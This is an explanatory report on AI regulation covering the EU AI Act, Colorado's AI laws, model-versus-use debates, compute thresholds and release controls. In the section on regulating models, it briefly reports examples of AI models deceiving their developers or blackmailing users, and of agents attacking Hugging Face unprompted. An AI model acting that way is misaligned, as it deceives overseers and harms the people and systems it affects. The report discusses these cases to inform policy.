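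Negotiators settled it on 8 December 2023, after three days of talks, by dividing general-purpose models into two tiers. Developers of all such models must keep technical documentation, give information to the businesses that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when a model's training used more than a certain amount of computation, must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The definition of systemic risk includes large-scale harm to fundamental rights as well as to public safety, so it can cover more of present-harm groups' concerns than the definition of "catastrophic risk" in California's SB 53.

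France, Germany and Italy got light duties for most models and a large role for codes of practice, while the Parliament and the civil-society groups got legal duties backed by fines. Dividing the models into tiers helped because the two sides could then argue over how much to require of which models, instead of whether to regulate them at all.

The Act now covers models sooner than it covers the high-risk uses the Commission designed it for. Duties for new general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Duties for high-risk uses were due in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in the AI Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Stand-alone systems now have until 2 December 2027, and systems embedded in products until 2 August 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the EU delayed the duties so that technical standards and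 guidelines would be ready first. When the Commission proposed the postponement, Euronews (2025) listed CV analysis among the uses it would affect. In the hiring example, the developer of a new model already has duties in Europe, but the retailer's high-risk duties are more than a year away.

The changes keep the Act's basic design. AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, describes them in *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted* as adjustments to deadlines and supervisors' powers within the same risk-based approach. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the changes also give a larger enforcement role to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models.

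### Colorado's attempt at a use-based law

Colorado made the most ambitious American attempt at a general use-based law, and its history suggests that regulating uses is no easier politically than regulating models. When Robert Rodriguez, now the Democratic leader of the state senate, introduced SB 24-205 in April 2024, the bill also imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models. According to DataGuidance's *Colorado*, they would have needed a copyright policy and a summary of training content, much as in the EU's lower tier. These duties do not appear in the official summary of the enacted law, Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

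The enacted law applied to AI systems that were a substantial factor in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance and similar matters. It required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Consumer groups wanted a stronger law. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology told The Colorado Sun (2024) that enforcement was weak and the small-business exemption too broad. He still thought the bill was as good as he could hope for, given that it basically originated in a model text by a company that sells HR software. The company, Workday, said it had worked with legislators in other states but not in Colorado.

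Businesses objected from the other side. The Colorado Technology Association complained that the definitions could cover almost any software, and that rejected applicants would appeal just because they disliked the result. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill on 17 May 2024 but asked legislators to reconsider it. In a letter quoted in Route Fifty's *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations* (2024), he objected that the law regulated the results of AI systems "regardless of intent". This was a disagreement about principle. Present-harm groups think a hiring system that ranks women lower is discriminatory even if nobody intended it, and that someone should have prevented it. People who think discrimination requires intent don't see this as discrimination.

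Attempts at a compromise failed in the 2025 session and again in a special session that August, when legislators moved the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026 (Colorado Legislative Council Staff, *SB 25B-004*, 2025). Polis then formed a working group of unions, consumer groups and business associations. All its members accepted a framework in March 2026, according to The Sum & Substance's *Once-controversial AI regulatory bill gets unanimous backing in first committee*.

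While the legislature prepared a new bill, Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April to block the old law. The Justice Department joined the suit, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional differences in outcome between groups. On 27 April a federal magistrate judge suspended enforcement until the court ruled on xAI's request to block the law (Bloomberg Government, *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*, 2026).

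The legislature passed the replacement, SB 26-189, by 34 votes to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, less than two weeks after it was introduced. Polis signed it on 14 May, and it applies to decisions from 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

| Subject | 2024 law | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Notice to the people affected, and documentation from developers to deployers |
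| Checks for bias | Impact assessments and yearly reviews, which helped a deployer to show reasonable care | No such duty |
| Rights after a rejection | Correction of wrong data; appeal to a person if technically feasible | Explanation within 30 days; correction of wrong data; review by a person if commercially reasonable |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, with 60 days to correct most violations until 2030 |

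In KUNC's *Colorado's AI compromise would drop requirement* (2026), Rodriguez called the new version "more of a notice bill". Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, the retailer in the example can satisfy the first duty with a prominent notice near the application form. If it rejects a woman whom the software ranked low, it must describe the software's role within 30 days and tell her how to learn the software's name and the kinds of personal data it used. She can correct a wrong date in her employment record, but not a score or a prediction. She can also ask for a review by a trained person who has the authority to overturn the decision and must not simply accept the software's output.

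She still can't tell from her own rejection whether the software ranks women lower in general. Somebody would have to compare the results of all the applicants, which the new law doesn't require. If she finds evidence elsewhere, she can sue under Colorado's existing discrimination law, where the retailer and the developer share liability according to their fault. The new law voids contracts that would shift one party's liability for its own conduct to the other. This helps claimants, but only once they suspect discrimination, whereas the 2024 law would have required companies to look for it.

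The law exempts a general-purpose chatbot that gives people information if nobody markets or intends it for such decisions and its terms of use forbid them. If a manager pastes CVs into an ordinary chatbot and asks for a ranking, the developer need not supply documentation and is not liable for a use it did not intend. The retailer is probably still responsible because it intended the use, though the law's wording leaves some doubt.

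The unions and consumer groups in the People's Alliance for Responsible Technology called the replacement "a good first step", according to The Colorado Sun (2026). Javier Mabrey, a Democratic representative, voted for it but said that it did far too little and that consumers should be able to sue under it themselves. The state's budget supports his doubts about enforcement. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the law's first budget year, assuming the department would need less than half of one extra employee.

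The dispute has shifted to the attorney general's draft rules. On 26 October the US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. It also complained that the department had offered only a non-binding promise to focus on egregious and intentional violations (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). In joint comments filed the same day, the privacy organisation EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's group Fairplay objected that many of the draft rules would let deployers avoid responsibility. As of 20 November, the law was still due to start on 1 January (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

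### The case against regulating models

Many opponents of model-based rules compare AI to other general tools. The programmer Jeremy Howard argued that a model's creator cannot rule out harmful use any more than the maker of a web browser or a calculator can, and that if the law held creators liable anyway, only big companies with large legal teams could afford to make such tools (quoted in Willison 2024). He wanted rules for high-risk applications such as health care, criminal justice and critical infrastructure. Andreessen's venture capital firm, a16z, which invests in AI start-ups, points out that the law punishes someone who attacks a person with a hammer but has no special rules for how companies make hammers.

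*Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use*, an essay in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* (February 2026), argues that licences and limits on publication will burden the companies that obey them and do little to stop the others, because anyone can copy a published model at almost no cost. It proposes that duties rise with the risk of each use. An ordinary consumer chatbot would need little more than transparency and rules on acceptable use.

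An opinion article in Fortune (2026) argues that testing before release also has limits, because regulators would have to foresee every harmful task, every tool a model might use and every setting it might operate in, including tools that do not exist yet. It recommends continuously evaluating AI in real use, much as society supervises doctors and drivers.

The arguments for regulating uses are strong for bias in hiring, where the use determines most of the harm. They are much weaker for a model that can break into a hospital's network. A criminal gang will ignore any duty that a use-based law gives it, but a developer that controls access to its model can refuse the gang's request. The argument about copying applies mainly after a developer has published a model, and doesn't show that testing before publication is pointless. The comparison with hammers doesn't fit every product either. Governments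 regulate how companies make explosives and medicines because acting only after someone is harmed would be too late.

Supporters of model rules also reply that some harms involve no regulated "use". Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give two examples. A model might learn during training to deceive its developer. It might also blackmail its user, and it would make little sense to make the victim responsible for preventing this. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026, no customer had told them to, so a law on customers' uses of AI would probably not have covered the attack.

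Laws that regulate uses of AI can also be more burdensome. *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, from Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, discusses the view that regulating uses sounds more market-friendly but often reaches much further. His main example, with Ramakrishnan, is HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill. It would have required impact assessments from companies that developed, distributed or used AI in decisions with a material effect on someone's access to work or services. Ball and Ramakrishnan read "decision" so broadly that it could include a social network's choice of who sees a job advertisement. A business might then have to assess the network's software before posting a vacancy. They imagine a small business, but the bill exempted companies that the federal government classes as small, so the problem would have arisen for larger employers.

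Better drafting can solve part of this. Colorado's replacement law excludes advertising, search, spell-checkers and most spreadsheets, and it applies only when the software's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Each exclusion reduces the burden on harmless uses but gives companies another way to argue that the law does not apply to them. EPIC has roughly this worry about the draft rules.

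### The case for regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan see weaknesses in regulating either models or uses, so they conclude that laws on the most advanced AI should apply mainly to the companies that develop it. They estimate that there are five to ten such companies in the United States. Their sample legal text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale, and Ball joined the White House science office after they wrote the paper.

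They distinguish the trigger, which determines which companies a law covers, from the substance, which determines what those companies must do. They expect the companies at the frontier and their spending to change more slowly than the models, so legislators would need to revise a spending threshold less often than a technical one. Legislators would also find it easier to understand. A high threshold would spare start-ups and let officials concentrate on a few companies. They warn that a trigger based directly on dangerous abilities, though it might seem more precise, would give developers a reason not to look for such abilities.

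The main argument for regulating companies is that many dangers come from the company as a whole. A company might protect an algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, or quietly abolish a safety committee. It might also own two models that are dangerous only in combination, such as a capable agent without secret biological data and a much weaker model that has the data. Regulators who examine each model separately could miss all of these dangers.

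Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks and contrast them with drug manufacturers. A regulator can approve a drug once, because pills already sold rarely become more dangerous through something the manufacturer does later. A bank's products can become risky overnight if its internal controls fail, so regulators supervise the bank continuously. They think a frontier model is more like the bank's products, because developers keep modifying it and attackers keep finding new ways to manipulate it.

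Their approach also avoids the need to define when a modified model counts as new, which a law requiring a report on each new model must do. A low threshold for change would make companies report minor adjustments, while a high one could let a series of small changes add up to a dangerous one without any report. Under their approach, a company would report at regular intervals on any important abilities it had found in anything it was training, storing or offering. It would also report major decisions between those dates, whether it called the result a new model, an update or something else.

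The proposal leaves open how strict the rules should be. A legislature could require only disclosure, or also a chief risk officer, outside safety auditors, or constant supervision like that at nuclear power stations. Groups that disagree strongly about government power could therefore agree to regulate companies and still oppose each other's bills.

Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss two objections. The first is that companies might divide their spending among subsidiaries to stay below the limit. They reply that banking and labour law already treat companies under common control as one, and that the split would be obvious in an industry with so few leading developers. The second, which is harder to answer, is that dangerous abilities may spread to cheaper models, so that a company far below the limit could release one that helps people make biological weapons. They think rules for the leading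 companies would still be necessary, but admit that they have no very good answer for everyone else. This is a serious gap, since the main purpose of the proposal is to prevent severe harm, and it would grow if the cost of building a capable model kept falling.

Their sample text also depends on models more than the argument suggests. Spending counts only if it is meant to produce a model with wide-ranging abilities comparable to human thinking, so a company and a regulator could still disagree about which projects to include. That is unlikely to matter for a company that spends $20 billion on AI, but it could decide whether the law covers one that spends just over $1 billion.

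Present-harm groups have a different reason to be dissatisfied. Ball and Ramakrishnan expressly exclude narrow systems that process insurance claims or recognise faces, and the maker of the retailer's recruitment software would almost certainly spend too little to be covered. They don't argue that such systems should therefore go unregulated, and they accept that some uses may need new laws, but their proposal alone would not help the rejected applicant.

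In *AI Is Not A Product*, Leicht reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. He argues that product rules work badly for AI because they are based on whether a product's harms are acceptable, while AI's benefits and harms fall in many areas at once. He wants policy to focus on the companies that build AI and on who controls data, computing power and models.

Legislators can also combine the approaches. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, as an intermediate step, a law that identifies a company by a model it has trained but regulates the company's conduct more widely. California's SB 53 is similar. It identifies large frontier developers by their revenue and the computation used to develop their models, and requires them to assess catastrophic risk from both internal use and public release of models. California also regulates uses separately. Zweifel-Keegan notes that the state's privacy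 rules on automated decisions take effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as Colorado's law. From that date, a large California employer that ranks applicants with a frontier model will have duties to the applicants, and the model's developer will have separate duties concerning catastrophic risk.

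## Compute thresholds: which developers the rules cover

SB 53 identifies a frontier model by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled, and a chip's performance in operations per second to the car's speed. The EU's threshold for the most capable models is 10^25 operations, a 1 followed by 25 zeros, and the usual American threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26.

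### Why lawmakers chose training compute

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the first government measure to use a compute threshold. It required developers to report the results of safety tests on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it on returning to office. The EU adopted its own threshold in 2024.

Regulators set thresholds by computation mainly because they can apply them before a model's release. Nobody knows before release how many people will use a model, and nobody can test its abilities until it exists. But companies reserve chips and money for a large training run long in advance, so they know roughly how much computation it will take. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the EU's law expects developers to know before they finish a model that it will cross the threshold, and gives them two weeks to notify the EU's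 AI Office.

The link between computation and danger is indirect. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes it as a chain of three correlations. More training compute lowers a model's loss, the measure of its errors in prediction. Lower loss usually brings greater ability. Greater ability makes misuse more dangerous and leads more people to rely on the model. Each correlation is imperfect, and ability can arrive in jumps. During the development of GPT-3, for example, performance on arithmetic rose well above chance only at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is "a very crude proxy for risk".

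Supporters of compute thresholds defend them because the alternatives are harder to use. A company can tune a model to do badly on a particular test, but cutting the computation while keeping the same methods makes the model worse. Cloud providers can check how much computation a customer used without seeing the customer's data or code. Training with more compute also costs more. Heim and Koessler estimate that a final training run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million in chip rental and one of 10^25 about $7 million, before salaries and failed experiments. A high threshold therefore exempts almost every university and start-up.

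### Two ways to estimate it

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept two methods for estimating training compute, one based on the model's design and the other on the hardware used.

The design-based method multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens, the fragments of text that the model learns from, and then by six. The six is an approximation. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

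6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

That is nearly four times the EU line and well under half the American one.

The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips by their speed, by the share of that speed the developer actually achieves, and by the time in seconds. Suppose a developer runs 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 35% utilisation:

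20,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × (8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 6 × 10^25 operations

This model is also above the EU threshold and below the American one. At 60% utilisation, the same chips would perform just over 10^26 operations in the same time, putting the model above both thresholds. Outsiders have to guess the actual utilisation, which the developer can read from its own records.

Both methods leave open which computation counts. After the main training run, or pre-training, developers improve a model by fine-tuning it on selected examples and by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. In 2024 Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total. That reason has weakened, because *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning has become more important relative to pre-training. The EU counts all computation that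 improves the model before release, including what is used to generate artificial training data. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts the original run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. If the developer in the second example used another 5 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, its total would reach 1.1 × 10^26, above the American threshold, though neither stage would exceed it alone.

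Companies often keep their models' training compute secret. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, sometimes infers it from a model's test scores. When Epoch checked this method against models with known figures, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is too imprecise to settle a case near a threshold. Epoch's list from mid-2025 put OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 operations. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites Epoch for a May 2026 count that places the same model above 10^26.

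### The triggers compared

| Law or bill | Lower trigger | Higher trigger |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^23 operations, if the model generates language, or images or video from text | More than 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | The same, plus more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | The same, plus more than $500 million in revenue |
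| FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26 operations | Two higher tiers based on revenue and AI spending |

The EU's lower figure is only a guideline for deciding whether a model is general-purpose, and the Commission allows exceptions in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even at 10^24 operations. The higher figure, 10^25, creates a legal presumption of systemic risk, which a developer can contest. Neither figure depends on the company's size. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 as posing systemic risk. Its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) lists the number of users and the model's access to tools among the criteria. The 2026 amendments left the threshold at 10^25 (European Commission, *Article 51*).

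In the American state laws, company size determines how heavy the duties are. Under SB 53, anyone who trains a model above 10^26 operations must publish a report on it at release and tell the authorities about serious safety incidents. "Large" frontier developers, a category defined by revenue, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* correctly explains that the revenue test applies only to this category, but some descriptions, such as CSIS's, treat the law as covering only developers with at least $500 million in revenue.

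The FRONTIER Act has three tiers, and each includes the duties of the one below, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*.

| Tier | Who is in it | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Report on each new model at release; reports of critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Published safety framework, yearly independent audit, registration, reports on catastrophic risk from internal use |
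| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuing assessment by an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that the government licenses |

The revenue and AI spending thresholds are totals for the preceding 36 months and include affiliated companies, so they are lower than they look next to California's yearly figure. A company with revenue of $17 million a year exceeds the $50 million threshold, and one that spends $334 million a year on AI exceeds the $1 billion threshold. The bill counts AI spending however the company's accountants record it, including spending on security and evaluation as well as training.

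### Three invented developers

Three hypothetical developers illustrate these differences. The first is a laboratory that has spent $4 billion over three years, has sold nothing, and has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. The second is a large company that earned $30 billion and spent $40 billion on AI in the same period, and trained its newest model with 5 × 10^26 operations. The third is a small firm with yearly revenue of $3 million. It uses 10^23 operations to adapt an open model for customer service, which another company trained with 4 × 10^25 operations.

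| | Rich laboratory, no revenue | Giant | Small firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Full systemic-risk duties once it places the model on the EU market | Full systemic-risk duties | No duties as a model developer |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Basic duties only | Full duties of a large developer | Not covered |
| FRONTIER Act | Lowest tier | Highest tier | Not covered |

The laboratory shows the weakness of a revenue test. It has spent four times the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion minimum for the middle tier, but that tier also requires more than $50 million in revenue. Without sales, the laboratory needs no published safety framework or yearly audit, however dangerous its research. A single contract worth $60 million would move it up a tier. It would have had even fewer obligations under the draft Great American AI Act of June 2026, which counted a company as a frontier developer only if it had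 more than $50 million in revenue. The sponsors removed this minimum from the lowest tier when they wrote the FRONTIER Act seven weeks later.

The small firm is not covered in Europe because a business that adapts someone else's model becomes a model provider only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute. In this case, that is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, which would cost about $9 million at Heim and Koessler's prices, three times the firm's yearly revenue. If the firm did cross that threshold, its duties would normally cover only the changes it had made. If it had modified a model in the systemic-risk class, however, it would have to follow all the systemic-risk rules, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains. The European Commission expects the rule to exclude most fine-tuning, according to its *General FAQ*.

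American law is less clear about this firm if the open model it starts from is above 10^26. The FRONTIER Act's total includes the original run and any fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If that total includes an original run by another developer, a firm with $3 million in revenue becomes a frontier developer when it makes its first small adjustment. If only the firm's own computation counts, it has no duties. The second reading fits the bill's purpose better, but adding a sentence to the definition would remove the doubt.

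### Does the number track danger?

Researchers disagree about whether to use compute thresholds at all. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) sorts them into three camps: those who support thresholds if lawmakers design them well, those who reject them as a poor proxy for risk, and those who would combine them with other measures.

Sara Hooker, who then led the research laboratory of the language model developer Cohere, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast, because better data can replace some of the computation and small models increasingly outperform large ones. She also pointed out that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 operations over other numbers. Well-documented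 harms, such as abusive text and leaks of private information from the training data, appear in models far below either threshold.

Hooker gives examples of small models outperforming large ones, but the law counts training operations, not parameters. In one example, Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed BLOOM, with 176 billion. BLOOM trained on only about 0.37 trillion tokens, which by the formula above took about 4 × 10^23 operations. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, another of her examples, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which took about 7 × 10^23. A small model can therefore have more training compute than a large one. Her comparison of Llama 3 with Falcon is stronger, because Falcon, with 180 billion parameters and about 3.5 trillion training tokens, used roughly five times as much computation as the Llama model and still performed worse.

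Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had misjudged what thresholds are for. They argue that a threshold should only identify models that deserve a closer look, much as an EU law on online platforms imposes extra duties on services with at least 45 million users. Tests of a model's abilities should then determine which precautions its developer must take. They add that most AI rules, including those on copyright and discrimination, should not depend on compute.

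This answers the complaint that compute is a poor measure of danger, as long as the law imposes only modest duties on developers above the threshold. It doesn't help with dangerous models below the threshold, because nobody will examine them more closely. Governor Newsom gave this reason when he vetoed SB 1047, warning that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as large ones and that the public could feel falsely secure. Four developments make the problem more serious.

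According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, better algorithms have had the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months. At that rate, a developer could match today's 10^26-operation model with 10^25 operations in about two and a half years. Computation per dollar also doubles roughly every two years. Over that period, the two trends together would cut the cost of the final training run from $70 million to about $3 million. Heim and Koessler distinguish this gradual progress, which regulators can follow, from deliberate evasion. That distinction is fair, but a fixed threshold becomes less protective in either case.

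Distillation means training a small model on the answers of a larger one, which can transfer much of the larger model's ability at a fraction of the cost. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute, apparently because the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a cheap and capable model called R1 in January 2025. The final law dropped the clause. CSIS thinks the legislators realised that a rule naming one technique would miss later ones. Michigan's HB 4668, still a bill, relies on cost instead. It would cover a developer that has spent more than $100 million on compute for its models in a year, and any of that developer's models that cost more than $5 million. This might cover a cheap model that comes from a very expensive research programme.

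*Beyond Training* (2026) reports four techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos identified for staying below a compute threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, enlarge a model it already has, or give the finished model more computation when it runs. Rules that add up the computation from all training stages, as in the EU and the FRONTIER Act, make the first and third techniques less useful for avoiding regulation. These rules work less well when someone else did the earlier training.

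**Computation at run time.** Newer models can work on a hard problem for much longer before answering, which often improves the result. Epoch declined to estimate the training compute of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 from its test scores because the extra running time had raised them. *Beyond Training* finds that no existing regime imposes a duty based on this kind of computation, but it still considers training thresholds useful for deciding which models to examine. Evaluators could partly account for run-time computation by testing covered models with generous running time. No one is required to test a model below the threshold this way, even though someone might run it on thousands of chips.

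Hooker proposes to replace the fixed compute threshold with one that covers a set top share of each year's new models. Regulators would rank the models by several measures of performance as well as by compute. This threshold would not become obsolete, but developers could no longer know before training whether the rules would apply to them, since that would depend on what their competitors released. The rules would also always cover some developer, even in a year when no model was dangerous.

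### How many models cross each line

The number of models covered depends on where the threshold is set. By Epoch's count, at least 324 models were probably above 10^23 operations in May 2025. By the middle of that year, Epoch had identified 33 above 10^25, the EU line, and another 22 that it could not rule out. CSIS's count for May 2026 has three models above 10^26 (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. That makes about 18 above the EU line, fewer than Epoch had identified a year earlier. A model's training compute doesn't fall over time, so the two counts must differ in which estimates they accept.

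Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (range 10 to 80), with a central projection of 235 for 2030. These figures extrapolate from past growth in investment, chip performance and the number of new models. The projection also implied about ten such models by the start of 2026, whereas CSIS could count only three that May. Growth may have been slower than Epoch expected, but secrecy probably explains part of the gap. For example, Epoch's 2025 list includes a low-confidence guess of 1.5 × 10^26 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which is not among CSIS's three.

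If the number of models above the threshold grew tenfold, the number of companies to supervise might grow less, since one developer may release several models a year. But regulators would have at least one report to read for each model, and Epoch concludes that governments will have to handle many more models or raise the threshold.

### High lines and low lines

No single number suits all the supporters of regulation. A threshold of 10^26 covers a few of the most powerful models and leaves out nearly every system that present-harm groups complain about. The retailer's recruitment software would be exempt, as would most companion chatbots that run on smaller models. Software that scores criminal defendants would also be exempt, since it takes almost no compute to train by comparison. Hooker made a similar point about the 2023 executive order, whose threshold no model in public use had reached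 when she wrote. She argued that governments with few technical staff should at least say which future risks justify spending their time on models that do not exist yet. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a briefing for policymakers based on her essay, warns that thresholds could divert safety work from near-term harms. Cohere has an interest in the debate because it would have to comply with some of these rules, but the argument doesn't depend on that interest.

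Lowering the threshold would mostly bring in the wrong systems. The Commission learned this while writing its guidelines. Its consultation draft suggested 10^22 operations for a general-purpose model, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) records. The final version says 10^23, and a footnote explains that the Commission's examples below that figure were models that universities and non-profit groups had trained purely for research. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a run of 10^23 operations costs about $70,000, which an academic department might afford. Even a threshold of 10^22 would cover a harmless research model and miss a simple formula that decides who gets a loan.

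Present-harm groups therefore gain little from arguing over the compute threshold and more from separate rules on how AI is used, which is where Heim and Koessler would also put most protection against discrimination. The number of users may be a better trigger for some of these groups' concerns. Heim and Koessler suggest combining it with training compute to catch the most widely used models. The EU can already consider it when deciding whether to designate a model below 10^25, so a popular chatbot that runs on a medium-sized model could come under the systemic-risk rules. American frontier laws don't give regulators this option.

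Catastrophic-risk groups also face a trade-off in setting the threshold. A high threshold misses dangerous models that are cheap to train, while a low one gives start-ups and universities a reason to oppose the bill and makes officials spend time on harmless models. FRONTIER's tiers reduce this conflict by imposing the expensive duties, such as continuing assessment by an IVO, only on companies that can easily pay for them.

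### Who may move the number

Because any fixed threshold will become outdated, supporters also argue about who should have the power to change it. Heim and Koessler see more efficient algorithms as a reason to lower it. They think regulators should raise it if the models it covers turn out to be safe, or if cheaper chips bring in many small companies that would find the duties a heavy burden.

The EU lets the Commission change the compute thresholds or designate individual models. Article 51 of the AI Act requires it to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and names algorithmic improvements and better hardware as reasons. The Commission has said it could change the value or add further thresholds. Designation lets it cover one dangerous small model without changing the general threshold.

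California's law, SB 53, provides for regular recommendations on whether to update the definitions, and New York gives officials some power to make rules. Legislators removed a clause from an early version of SB 53 that would have required the attorney general to report to the legislature with a proposal if he concluded that smaller developers behind the frontier could create substantial catastrophic risk. Only a new law could then have added those developers. CSIS calls this slower than the European method but more democratic.

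Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security may raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but may not lower them. The official must review the thresholds at least every two years, decide whether an increase is warranted and publish the reasons. A change takes effect no sooner than 180 days after publication and applies only to later obligations.

This fits badly with the bill's own criteria, which require the Under Secretary to set thresholds that cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest, taking account of advances in algorithms and hardware. If those advances made a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations able to help design a biological weapon, the criteria would require a lower threshold, but the law would not allow it. Only Congress could apply the rules to that model's developer, including the Secretary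 of Commerce's power to suspend a dangerous model.

There are respectable reasons to let the Under Secretary raise the threshold but not lower it. Deciding whom a law covers is ordinarily the legislature's job, and a small company can plan more easily if an official can't suddenly bring it under federal supervision. Epoch also projects a growing number of models above 10^26, so the threshold is more likely to need raising than lowering. But while a threshold that is too low makes some harmless developers write unnecessary reports until the Under Secretary raises it, one that is too high means nobody has to report on a dangerous model until Congress passes another law.

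## How much power the government should have over a model's release

Compute thresholds determine which developers a law covers. Lawmakers must then decide whether those developers need permission to release a model, and what officials may do when a developer builds a dangerous one. Supporters of AI regulation differ widely on both questions, because their answers depend on how much they trust companies, officials and judges.

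### Seven instruments

The table lists the main instruments from weakest to strongest. The last column matters a great deal because AI companies replace their best models every few months, so a developer whose model stays on sale during a two-year lawsuit has in practice won.

| Instrument | Example | Who decides | Who has to prove the case | Is the model available meanwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
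| Publication duty | California's SB 53 | The developer | The attorney general, who must show that the developer broke a reporting duty or its own published commitments | Yes |
| Independent audit | The FRONTIER Act's yearly audit | The developer, whatever the auditor reports | The auditor has to support its findings but cannot stop a release | Yes |
| Duty of care | SB 1047 | A court, usually after harm has occurred | Whoever sues | Yes |
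| Court order | Anthropic's draft bill of 2026 | A federal judge | The Commerce Department | Yes, until the judge orders otherwise |
| Emergency order | Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce | The Secretary, if the developer asks for a hearing | No |
| Licensing | The Blumenthal–Hawley framework of 2023 | A regulator | The developer | No |
| Prohibition | The Statement on Superintelligence | Lawmakers | Anyone who wants to lift the ban | Nobody may build it |

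When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the bill would formalise what the leading developers already did and fine them if they broke their published commitments. A company can therefore comply by making modest commitments and keeping them. The FRONTIER Act would limit this by having the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security set minimum requirements for the published safety frameworks, but a bad audit would still not stop a release.

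A duty of care requires a developer to take reasonable precautions and usually leaves a court to judge afterwards whether it did. California's SB 1047 contained such a duty, and an early version let the state's attorney general sue over poor precautions before any catastrophe occurred. In 2024 Anthropic asked legislators to focus on punishing companies for actual catastrophes, since the industry was still working out how to prevent them. Legislators removed most of the power to sue in advance, but Governor Newsom vetoed the bill anyway. New York made a similar concession. In June 2025 its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that barred developers from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the version Governor Hochul accepted in December relies on publication and reporting instead.

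The EU already has a power close to an emergency order. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission may ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and it can fine a developer that refuses. Developers don't need the Commission's permission before releasing a model.

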